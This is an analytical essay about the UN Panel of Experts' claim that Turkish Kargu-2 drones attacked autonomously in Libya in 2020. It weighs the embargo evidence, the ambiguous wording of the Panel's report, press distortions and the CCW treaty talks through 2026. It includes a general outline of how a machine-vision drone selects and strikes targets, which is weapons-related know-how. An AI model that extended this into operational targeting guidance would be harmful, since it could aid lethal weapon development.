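# The argument that Libya's Kargu-2 case shows autonomous weapons will spread to embargoed wars

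## The argument and who has made it

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish-built attack drone that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors UN sanctions on the country, reported that a year earlier government forces had used drones, including the Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters. The Panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system, the diplomatic term for a weapon that picks and attacks targets on its own. Libya was under a UN arms embargo at the time.

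That report led to the argument that if autonomous weapons got past an embargo into one civil war, they will get into others, and that states need new international law to prevent this. The argument combines the claims that the embargo was breached, that a weapon attacked without an operator, and that such weapons will spread to other wars. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### The war, the weapon and the talks

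On 4 April 2019 armed groups under the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the Government of National Accord (GNA), which the UN recognised and Turkey backed. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints the Panel's outline of what followed. Both sides received growing foreign support. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive; GNA forces regained the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June. A ceasefire followed in October. The Panel thought that advanced Turkish weapons had decided a war that had until then been low-technology. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the war was apparently, in legal terms, a "non-international armed conflict", roughly a civil war.

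The Security Council imposed the embargo in 2011, banning the supply of arms to Libya in paragraph 9 of resolution 1970. An "embargoed war" is any armed conflict that takes place in a territory, or involves a party, under a UN arms embargo.

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that waits over an area and then dives into a target. An older example, Israel's Harpy, dates from the 1980s. It can circle for up to nine hours, scanning for emissions from air-defence radars, and dives into any radar it finds. With other loitering munitions, a soldier chooses the target from a video feed. The Kargu-2 can be controlled manually or steer itself by machine vision, so its presence alone does not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

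The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Its sensors match what they detect against a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The person who launches it does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike.

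States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. The treaty now has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts open to every party. A Review Conference meets every five years and can give the group a new mandate.

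### Four steps

Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Kargu-2s reached Libya despite the arms embargo. "What the UN Panel reported, and on what evidence" tests this.
2. They were autonomous weapons, and the forces that launched them used them as such. The same section gives the Panel's grounds for saying so; "Whether the Kargu-2 attacked without an operator" tests the claim itself.
3. What happened in Libya will happen in other embargoed wars. "Whether the case predicts spread to other embargoed wars" tests this.
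4. States therefore need new, binding rules on autonomous weapons. The section on spread also asks whether a treaty would work where an embargo failed.

The steps depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. A Kargu-2 steered by a soldier all the way to its target would also have broken the embargo, so the breach shows nothing about autonomy. The forecast requires both the breach and the autonomous use, plus some reason to think Libya is typical. The call for a treaty does not require the forecast, and most people who make that call do not rely on it.

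### Who has argued what

No statement found from the 2021 talks or later ones includes all four steps. The list is a reconstruction from the arguments of people who each made part of it.

Campaigners almost immediately used Libya to argue for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* quotes the Panel, notes that no earlier UN report had recorded the use of autonomous weapons, and urges states to negotiate prohibitions and regulations. (The campaign is a coalition of more than 270 organisations in 70 countries, according to one of its founders, Human Rights Watch (2025).) In a 2021 news article, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, Mary Wareham, the arms advocacy director of Human Rights Watch, said that loitering munitions showed human control over life-and-death decisions was eroding, and that countries should negotiate a ban on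 fully autonomous weapons. The Dutch peace group PAX also cited the Panel in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, and worried that the Kargu could use facial recognition against people.

The campaign, in its response, and Wareham, in the quoted remarks, use Libya to argue for a treaty because the technology is already in use and no specific rules govern it. Neither makes a claim about whether it will appear in another embargoed war.

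Most warnings about the spread of autonomous weapons leave out Libya. The fullest is in a briefing that Human Rights Watch (2021) published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic before that December's Review Conference. It predicts an arms race among states and then a spillover to groups or states "that may not care about civilian protection", because autonomous weapons need no rare materials and are easier to mass-produce than nuclear weapons. This reasoning does not depend on what happened outside Tripoli. The worry also extends beyond people who want a treaty, since the expert group had agreed by consensus on the need to address the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring such weapons.

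The ICRC is harder to count as a supporter of the argument. In its statement to the expert group on 3 August 2021, which Rešlová reprints, it called for binding rules and warned that militaries were interested in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and with less supervision. But it did not cite Libya, and it described current use as "highly constrained", mostly against military objects, away from civilians and under close human supervision. That description is hard to reconcile with the Panel's report, five months earlier, of drones chasing a retreating army. Moyes (2021), in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, also made the campaign's case that month without relying on Libya, basing its demands on human dignity, legal protection and the risk of unpredictable harm.

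A few writers connect the Libyan case to a forecast about the spread of autonomous weapons. The closest to the full argument is *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, written about six months before the 2021 Review Conference. It treats the embargo breach as certain. It predicts that the earliest adopters will be actors "willing to have a go at using highly imperfect weapons", with little concern for who else gets hurt, and that the rich, risk-averse states now leading the technology will adopt the weapons later. It asks the Review Conference to act on the problem.

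The commentary comes closest to making the whole argument, but it weakens one step and softens two others. It says that the drones were probably not fully autonomous ("probably not quite killer robots") and that the Panel gave too little technical detail to tell. Its forecast is about careless users in general, whether or not they are under an embargo. It also raises the question of how states might fashion "future norms", which need not mean a treaty.

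Press articles link Libya to proliferation more quickly. Middle East Eye wrote that Turkey's supply of the weapons to Tripoli was "raising fears of the proliferation of such weapons in other conflicts", without saying in that passage whose fears they were. Dawes suggested in *UN fails to agree on ‘killer robot’ ban* that historians might date the next great arms race from the report on Libya. An arms race among states spending billions on research is a different prediction from the spread of weapons to embargoed civil wars, and Libya would be odd evidence for an arms race.

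This record has a gap. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists hundreds of interventions, several by Turkey, and refers readers to UN audio archives for the speeches. A delegate may well have made the whole argument in one of those speeches.

Farge (2021), in *U.N. chief urges action on 'killer robots' as Geneva talks open*, reported for Reuters that the Panel's findings on Libya had helped increase pressure on negotiators at the Geneva talks. World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* had expected this, though it acknowledged that some of the coverage might be overblown.

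### The states that said no

By 2021 most governments that spoke in the expert group wanted new law. Acheson (2021), a campaigner with the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported from the August session in *Convergence against killer robots*. The report lists more than twenty states that called for a binding instrument, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines, as well as the Non-Aligned Movement.

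Some states refused more firmly than others. Russia held that existing international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, was sufficient, and would accept nothing beyond a non-binding manual or compendium. The United States also thought existing law adequate but promoted a voluntary code of conduct. Bruun lists ten states that warned, to varying degrees, against regulating too early, arguing that autonomous weapons might bring military and humanitarian benefits: Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Turkey, whose weapons the Panel had found in Libya, also joined India and the United States in calling the draft political declaration premature. Acheson reports that Israel called a mandate to negotiate a treaty "a radical path", and that several of these delegations argued the weapons would save lives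 and reduce accidents.

The Libyan case does not affect most of the opponents' arguments. A government that thinks the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons can accept the Panel's account, conclude that somebody may have broken those laws, and still see no need for new ones. However, *Disrupting denialism* (Acheson, 2021) also attributes to the opponents in general the claim that autonomous weapons do not yet exist, so nobody can know their risks. If the Panel was right about the Kargu-2, that claim was already out of date. Rebutting it was probably the most useful contribution the Libyan case could make in Geneva, but the rebuttal works only if the drones attacked without an operator.

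The 2021 Review Conference opened with no recommendations to adopt because the expert group had failed to agree on any the week before (Acheson, 2021, *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*). The parties kept the group going, gave it ten days of meetings in 2022, and again required it to work by consensus (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022).

### November 2026

Five years later the majority had grown. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the Seventh Review Conference. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that campaigners were citing newer wars, saying armies had tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The UN's leadership was more guarded than its own Panel had been. When Secretary-General António Guterres and the president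 of the Red Cross renewed their three-year-old appeal for rules, PBS noted that neither organisation had confirmed any use on the battlefield.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules before the conference. The most detailed account of the week is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), from the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. It reports that early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

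Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument".

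According to Løvold, the text was then reduced overnight from a "framework protocol" to a "protocol", and then to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone. The pro-treaty states gave way because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Løvold holds the United States equally responsible for the result, though in this account Russia made the last objections and the United States contributed mainly by weakening the text earlier.

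The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not open treaty negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. The expert group will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any one of the 128 parties can block it.

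## What the UN Panel reported, and on what evidence

The claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people in Libya goes back to two sentences in paragraph 63 of the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The paragraph is in a chapter on the arms embargo. The Panel was describing the GNA's recovery to illustrate how breaches of the embargo had changed the war, and was not investigating autonomous weapons there.

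In this account, Haftar's forces held the roads into Tripoli at the end of 2019 and had the advantage in the air over most of the country. The GNA had some Bayraktar TB-2s, which are remotely piloted Turkish combat drones, but Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems shot them down easily. Turkey signed a military cooperation agreement with the GNA on 27 November 2019, then sent frigates, air-defence missiles and military advisers. Haftar lost his advantage in the air early in 2020, which opened the way for the GNA's spring offensive. The Kargu-2 appears near the end of the account, after the howitzers and rocket launchers that supported the breakout from Tripoli.

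The Panel examined particular attacks elsewhere in its report. It collected official statements and a technical report on an air strike that killed cadets at Tripoli's military academy. It said its imagery was too poor to identify the weapon behind the explosions that killed 17 civilians in Qasr Bin Ghashir. Paragraph 63 has no comparable analysis of any Kargu-2 strike, and gives no place, date, number of drones or death toll for one.

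### The wording of paragraph 63

In the first sentence, the Panel writes that supply convoys and retreating Haftar forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Panel then adds "and other loitering munitions". STM makes the Kargu-2.

The Panel reports that weapons it considered autonomous attacked retreating forces, but it does not say which attacks they made, or how many. In paragraph 64 it says that retreating units faced "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". The earlier sentence has "or" instead of "and", so read strictly, it would be true even if Bayraktars had carried out every attack. Paragraph 64 suggests that this reading is too strict.

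The words "such as" present the Kargu-2 as one example of a lethal autonomous weapons system, but the Panel does not name the others. The phrase "and other loitering munitions" could mean that all loitering munitions are such systems, or that other loitering munitions also took part. The plural "systems" may also cover the Israeli Harpy, which picks out radars without an operator and which the Panel had identified on the GNA's side in April 2020. "Remotely" may simply mean "from a distance", since the Panel also writes of "remote air attacks" in general, though it might suggest a soldier at a screen.

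In the second sentence, the Panel writes that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator, which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The connection is normally a line-of-sight radio link. Bode and Watts's *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) explains that it joins the Kargu-2 to a ground control station, which for weapons of this kind is usually a toughened laptop or tablet. The operator can use the link to select a target and inspect it on video before the strike. A weapon that does not require the link may still have it, so the Panel's sentence would still be accurate if an operator had watched, or even chosen, every target over a working connection. Similarly, "programmed" describes only how somebody had set the weapons up, and the Panel does not go on to say that a particular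 drone found and struck a target in that mode.

The word "find" is the passage's strongest support for autonomy, because it implies that the weapon searches for its own target after launch, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile also needs no data link, but it homes in on a target that a soldier picked before launch. The only other support in the passage is the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which the Panel applies without defining it.

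The Lieber Institute summarised the passage as reporting "a possible use" of such systems. That summary understates how confidently the Panel applied the label, but it fairly describes what the Panel established about any actual attack.

### The sources

Footnote 43, attached to the heading above paragraphs 60 to 65, lists the sources for the whole account without matching any of them to specific claims. The Panel used confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, its own analysis and "social media commentary". It also used two published papers on how Turkey changed the course of the war, one from the PRIO Cyprus Centre and one from the Middle East Institute.

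The sentence on autonomy in paragraph 63 has no footnote, though some other sentences in the paragraph do. The Panel cites a news article for the announcement of the offensive and a confidential source for the jamming of Haftar's drones, which it describes in the sentence directly after the one on autonomy. The Panel also puts "fire, forget and find" in quotation marks without attributing the phrase to anyone.

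The Panel says it relied on corroborated evidence and kept to "the highest achievable standard of proof" although the pandemic restricted travel. Its experts went to Libya in late November 2020, more than five months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. They also got little help from Haftar's army, which had been under attack. Its liaison officer joined a videoconference in May 2020 but did not answer any of the Panel's correspondence.

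*Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, an article on the French military website Theatrum Belli, says the Panel's report relied mainly on testimony and social media. It adds that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how anyone could say they were flying fully autonomously. The claim about sources is a little unfair, given the UN mission's reports and the published papers. But the lack of radio intercepts is a serious problem for most of the list, because a soldier who watches or films a drone diving sees the same thing whether or not somebody is steering it.

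A person who prepared or launched the drones would have known how they were set and could have settled the matter. The Panel's "confidential military sources" might include such a person, but the Panel does not say so, and nobody outside it can check.

Paragraph 63 also cites annex 30, but directly after the name "Kargu-2" in the first sentence, not in the sentence about programming. The annex, titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", is one page long, as it is in the French edition (United Nations, 2021). Paragraph 76 says the Panel's infographics provide "the details and evidence of the major violations" of the embargo, so annex 30 is part of the case that Turkey supplied the drone. A photograph of a Kargu-2, whole or in pieces, can help to show that one reached Libya, but not whether an operator was connected when the drone attacked.

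### The embargo finding against Turkey

The Panel's finding on the embargo is much firmer. In Table 4, on transfers to the GNA's forces, the Panel lists the "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition" as a transfer of military materiel identified on 27 May 2020, and names Turkey as responsible.

The Panel allowed for the possibility that a Turkish-made drone had reached Libya through somebody else. In a note to the table, it says that it does not assume the country of manufacture took part in a breach unless it lists that country under "responsible". The Panel lists Turkey there for the Kargu-2, without qualification. It was less sure about an Iranian-made missile identified a month later, for which it wrote "Turkey highly probable". STM, which makes the Kargu-2, is also state-owned, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021).

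The wider pattern supports the entry. The best-documented case is the freighter *Bana*, which called at Tripoli in January 2020. The annexes describe written testimony from three crew members about the unloading of military equipment, photographs taken on board that show a Turkish howitzer and anti-aircraft gun, and a fuel receipt from Tripoli port. According to the crew, ten Turkish soldiers sailed with the cargo and two Turkish frigates escorted the ship. This evidence makes it hard to believe that the Kargu-2s arrived by a separate, innocent route, though it doesn't show how they travelled.

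The Panel called the embargo "totally ineffective" and the violations "extensive, blatant and repeated". It found violations by states backing both sides of the war, including the United Arab Emirates and Russia, which supplied Haftar. Turkey was still one of five states in breach in the Panel's most recent findings, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026).

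Turkey openly supported the GNA, the government that the UN recognised, and had signed a cooperation agreement with it. The obvious defence is that the GNA had asked for help. The Panel addressed a version of this defence from states it did not name, which had sent military assets to Libya with the GNA's approval. They cited a 2015 resolution in which the Security Council urged states to combat terrorism. The Panel replied that the embargo took precedence because the Council had adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers binding measures. On this reading, the GNA's consent did not make the deliveries lawful.

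Turkey, like Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, either did not answer the Panel's enquiries about arms trafficking and supply chains or answered without detail. The Panel counted this as "repeated non-compliance" with a separate duty to cooperate. It also faulted Turkey for failing to inspect suspicious cargo bound for Libya. On 10 June 2020, the Turkish navy used three frigates to stop an EU naval operation from inspecting the freighter *Cirkin*, saying the ship was under its protection. The ship unloaded secretly at Misrata the next day.

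This silence also makes the question of autonomy harder to settle, because Turkish delivery records could have shown which version of the Kargu-2 went to Libya and who trained its operators. The Panel's main text gives no delivery date, route or quantity for the drones.

### From paragraph 63 to a "first kill"

The Panel's letter to the Security Council is dated 8 March 2021, but the press did not report the passage until late May. UNIDIR credits Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling with reporting it first. Kallenborn, an analyst who writes about drones, published *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* (2021) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with the answer "Quite possibly" in the headline. He wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of an autonomous weapon using artificial intelligence to kill.

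News coverage did not always make clear that the attack was unconfirmed. On 29 May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, and only then added "if confirmed". Axios also thought the UN experts had implied that soldiers probably died. NPR's story of 1 June was more careful, and the text carried by KPBS (2021) points out that the report does not explicitly say the weapons killed anyone. But stations gave the story different headlines, and Connecticut Public (2021) ran it under one about a first battlefield killing. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* also has a headline about a killing, though its text concedes that the report does not establish whether anyone died or whether the drone was in autonomous or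 manual mode.

Some accounts also distorted paragraph 63 when quoting it. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reposted a CNET article that quotes the paragraph's first sentence but omits the combat drones and the "or" without marking the cut. The shortened sentence attributes all the hunting to the Kargu-2 and similar weapons. Stop Killer Robots made the same cut in its response but marked it with an ellipsis. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* said that, according to the report, the drones were programmed in "autonomous mode" to attack "without further human intervention". Paragraph 63 contains neither phrase, and its wording leaves open whether the drones attacked without human intervention.

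Two factual errors, the March date and the single skirmish, spread along with the story. WRVO (2021), carrying the NPR text, refers to "a March 2020 skirmish", and Al-Monitor says the drone was "likely used in March 2020". The Panel's only March date in this passage is the 27th, when the GNA's prime minister announced the offensive. The pursuit of retreating forces came "subsequently", after the breakout from Tripoli. The retreat ran from April to early June, and Haftar's forces left the Watiyah air base only on 18 May. An attack in the last days of March is possible, but April or May fits the account better, and the Panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May. The passage also describes harassment throughout the retreat rather than a single skirmish.

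The other error concerns the Panel's phrase "significant casualties", which in paragraph 64 refers to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. The Panel writes that combat drones and autonomous weapons together were defeating these systems, and continues: "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". That role is tracking aircraft by camera with the radar off, so "these" cannot mean retreating infantry. Yet The Verge's article, reprinted by Rešlová and among the more sceptical, says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) says that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 had contributed to the casualties. Crews may well have died when the systems were hit, but the Panel gives no figure and does not attribute any death to a Kargu-2.

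The UN declined *The New York Times*'s request for comment on the report, according to *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported STM's denial that its drone could strike autonomously. Kallenborn, whose article had started much of the coverage, told George Mason University that June, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

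## Whether the Kargu-2 attacked without an operator

In remarks that George Mason University published, Kallenborn went on, "but we know the weapon can". There is more evidence that the drone could choose and attack a target by itself than that anyone in Libya set it to do so, and there is even less evidence that it then hit a person.

### What the drone could do

The Kargu-2 weighs about 7 kilograms and can fly for about half an hour. An attack guided by its camera would go roughly like this:

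1. The operator launches the drone and gives it coordinates or an area, and it flies there by itself.
2. The camera feeds video to a computer on board. Software that has learned from labelled pictures marks shapes in each frame as "person" or "vehicle", usually with a score for how good the match is.
3. The operator, or a rule in the software, picks one of the marked objects as the target.
4. The software follows that object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.
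5. The drone dives and explodes close to the target.

STM advertises an "Automatic Target Recognition System", but Bode and Watts found no published specifications for it when they wrote *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*.

In his Theatrum Belli article, Olivier Dujardin worked out the operator's role from STM's brochures and videos. The operator manually marks a target and sends an attack order. The drone then dives by itself, but the radio link stays open so the operator can call off the attack or blow up the drone. Because the dive is automatic, the operator doesn't have to be a skilled pilot, and the drone can finish its dive if somebody jams the link in the last seconds. Dujardin compares it to a fire-and-forget missile.

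To remove the operator, a programmer would have to replace the choice at step 3 with a rule, such as "attack the first vehicle inside this area", and remove the need for an attack order. This is a small change to software that already recognises and follows objects, but making the resulting system reliable is much harder. Kallenborn told *The New York Times*, in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, that such a machine could easily mistake a farmer with a rake for a soldier with a gun.

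Dujardin goes further and says that the technology did not yet allow drones to attack on their own. Their software could recognise only broad classes such as vehicles and people, and a small drone has little computing power. These limits are a good reason to doubt STM's claim, reported by UNIDIR, that the drone had facial recognition. But they don't rule out a crude autonomous attack, in which the drone selects targets, however poorly, using only those broad classes.

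### STM's changing account

Before the Panel's report, STM marketed the Kargu-2 partly on its autonomy. In a 2018 video, the company called it an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with "both autonomous and manual modes", and showed it detecting and hitting a parked pickup truck. STM also said that machine learning let the drone respond to "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)", a line that The Verge quoted in the article Rešlová reprints. The video's claim that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates" is more modest than it sounds, because a person who enters the coordinates has chosen at least the place to hit.

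After the report, STM dropped "autonomous" from its description of the drone and wrote in a new brochure that the strike was "fully performed by the operator, in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". In a July 2021 press release, STM said the drone was autonomous only in navigation. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator had to press a button and could cancel the attack at any time before the strike. The EurAsian Times also quoted him as saying that autonomous technology was advancing fast, "but we are not there yet". He acknowledged that the software could tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. STM therefore accepted that the drone could recognise possible targets and denied only that it could attack one without approval.

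Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its description of the drone without changing the drone. The timing supports this view but doesn't show which description was accurate, since STM could have exaggerated in 2018 and told the truth in 2021. In a shorter article for the Red Cross's law blog, Bode and Watts (2023) describe a "latent capability" in some loitering munitions to attack without human assessment, and warn that armies may eventually use it to gain an advantage.

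Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, only partly supported STM. He also denied an autonomous attack, but said, in the rough English of TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field". He may have meant only that Turkey could build such a weapon. The rest of his denial was about the Turkish Armed Forces, which he said had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never attacked a target without being certain of it. If the GNA's own fighters launched some of the drones, that assurance does not cover those launches.

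In October 2023, an engineer who had worked on the Kargu told Federico Borsari, an analyst at the think tank CEPA, that nobody had programmed the drone to attack without human supervision.

STM has since gone back to advertising autonomy. In July 2025, STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus detecting a mock vehicle and a group of personnel. The drones split up without further orders, three diving at the people and three at the vehicle. In May 2026, one operator launched twenty Kargus with live warheads at a Turkish military exercise, and Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets", according to STM (2026). The company calls the targets "designated" but does not say whether the operator approved each dive. One person could hardly have checked twenty simultaneous dives, but could have approved them all in advance.

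These demonstrations show what STM was selling five or six years after the fighting around Tripoli, and the company could have rewritten the software several times by then. In 2020 the Kargu-2 could probably recognise and follow vehicles and people. It is unknown whether the version in Libya could strike them without an operator's approval. Kallenborn's "we know the weapon can" is too confident, because it rests mostly on STM's early marketing.

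### Whether anyone used it that way in Libya

The experts whom journalists consulted in June 2021 disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Kallenborn was the most inclined to think the drone had been used autonomously, telling the *Times* that the Panel's report "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone chose its own target and harmed someone. Kallenborn argued elsewhere that the only real question was whether "one KARGU-2 operator" had decided to use the autonomous mode against people.

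If the Kargu-2 had a mode for attacking without an operator, the claim requires only that someone used it on one flight. Dujardin sees little point in flying such a drone without a data link, but jamming could have given an operator a reason to do so if the link kept failing. The Panel describes jamming in this fighting, but it was against Haftar's drones, and nobody has shown that it disrupted the GNA's own.

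Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but that "we don't necessarily know if it was".

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that there was much of a story. Franke noted that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much control people kept over it or what effect it had. Loitering munitions had already fought in several other wars, and several manufacturers claimed that theirs could act by themselves. If Franke is right, Libya can't be called the first case. The argument about spread doesn't depend on Libya being first, but it does depend on the drones having attacked autonomously, and Franke, like McDonald, found the Panel's account of this too vague.

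Everyone who denies that the Kargu-2 attacked without an operator has an interest in denying it. STM wants to export the drone, and Turkish officials were already facing a finding that they had broken the embargo. The most believable denial comes from anonymous Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor, who said that the drones flew themselves to the target area and that operators on the ground then decided on the strikes. These sources are slightly more credible because they also confirmed that Kargu-2s had fought in Libya several times, which hurt Turkey's case on the embargo. However, Al-Monitor does not say how they knew.

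On the other side are the Panel's sentence about programming, which has no footnote, and Kallenborn's reading of it. Dujardin suspects that the Panel's experts extrapolated from STM's sales material at a time of excitement about artificial intelligence. Dujardin also suggests, without offering evidence, that they may have slanted the account to push states towards regulation. The suspicion about sales material is plausible, since the Panel's "fire, forget and find" is close to the "fire-and-forget" of STM's 2018 video. If it is correct, the advertising and the Panel's sentence count as a single piece of evidence.

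Supervised strikes, in which the drone can finish its dive after losing its link to the operator, would explain nearly everything in the Panel's passage. The exceptions are the word "find" and the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which are not enough to establish that a drone in Libya picked its own target.

### Whether it hit anyone

There is even less evidence that a Kargu-2 killed or wounded someone while choosing its own targets. An investigator would have to link a casualty to a particular drone and then establish how its operator had set it. McDonald noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. In comments carried by Connecticut Public, Franke questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties. Bode and Watts report that GNA forces used the Kargu-2 against a Pantsir air-defence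 system, but they do not say what happened to its crew or whether an operator chose the target.

Hitoshi Nasu, the lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute commentary, considers the debate about a first death misguided and is more concerned with what the drone could recognise. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and a retreating army is likely to include some. Software that labels every soldier "person" would not exclude them as targets. Nasu thinks a commander who knew this and launched the drone anyway might be ordering that no quarter be given, which is illegal even if the drone kills no one.

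In June 2026, *New Scientist*, which helped to break the Libya story in 2021, reported that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry had described a test two years earlier of fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The magazine's headline, reproduced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), implies that no such killing had been confirmed in Libya. The Ukrainian claim may need checking too, but it comes from someone in the industry who was willing to say how the drones were set. Nobody has publicly given a comparable account of a Kargu-2 in Libya.

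### What would settle it

Kallenborn told The Verge that eyewitnesses cannot tell whether a Kargu-2 is attacking autonomously or under an operator's control, because only the programming differs. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) therefore proposes using methods from drone forensics to check after an attack.

Mission logs from the ground station would be the best evidence. They could show when the operator marked a target and when the attack order went out, and a complete log with neither entry would point strongly to an autonomous strike. But the strikes most in doubt are likely to have the worst records, because weapons that work with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

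A Kargu-2 that crashed without exploding might still hold its software. If the software had no mode for attacking without approval, the claim of autonomous use would be wrong, at least for drones running the same version. If it had one, investigators would still need the settings for a particular flight to tell whether the mode was on. UNIDIR warns that even taking a weapon apart will not always reveal what it can do.

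Testimony from an operator would be easier to get than a log or a recovered drone. But an operator who had let a drone choose its own human targets would have good reasons to deny it, so the testimony would be most useful alongside one of the other two.

Radio records are easy to misread. A working link does not prove that the operator approved the strike, because the operator may only have been watching. Even in a supervised attack, jamming would be expected to cut the link seconds before impact. The case would be clearest if jamming cut the link before any target came into view and kept it cut until the drone hit a moving truck. The drone must then have found the truck by itself, since nobody could have marked it or typed in its position. Dujardin notes that even witnesses with radio equipment could have recorded this only if they knew the drone's frequencies in advance.

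No published account of the fighting cites a log, recovered software or a radio record. Verification is also difficult beyond Libya. According to Lawfare, a US government commission on artificial intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for technical ways to check compliance.

### The Harpy and the definition

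Even a complete log might not settle whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously, because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The usual test case is Israel's radar-hunting Harpy. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, explain that its users specify beforehand which radio frequencies it searches for. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, nevertheless advertises it as "fully autonomous".

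The Harpy is autonomous under the Red Cross definition, as its maker claims, because nobody chooses the particular radar it attacks. Borsari disagrees, regarding its behaviour as predictable and close to that of older automatic weapons, because it cannot learn or change its own rules and a person has fixed both the area and the range of frequencies. UNIDIR sets a still higher standard for true lethal autonomy, requiring abilities such as setting priorities among objectives or applying the laws of war. It also counts programming a drone for its mission as a form of human control. The Verge raised the concern that a definition broad enough to include the Harpy would also include land mines.

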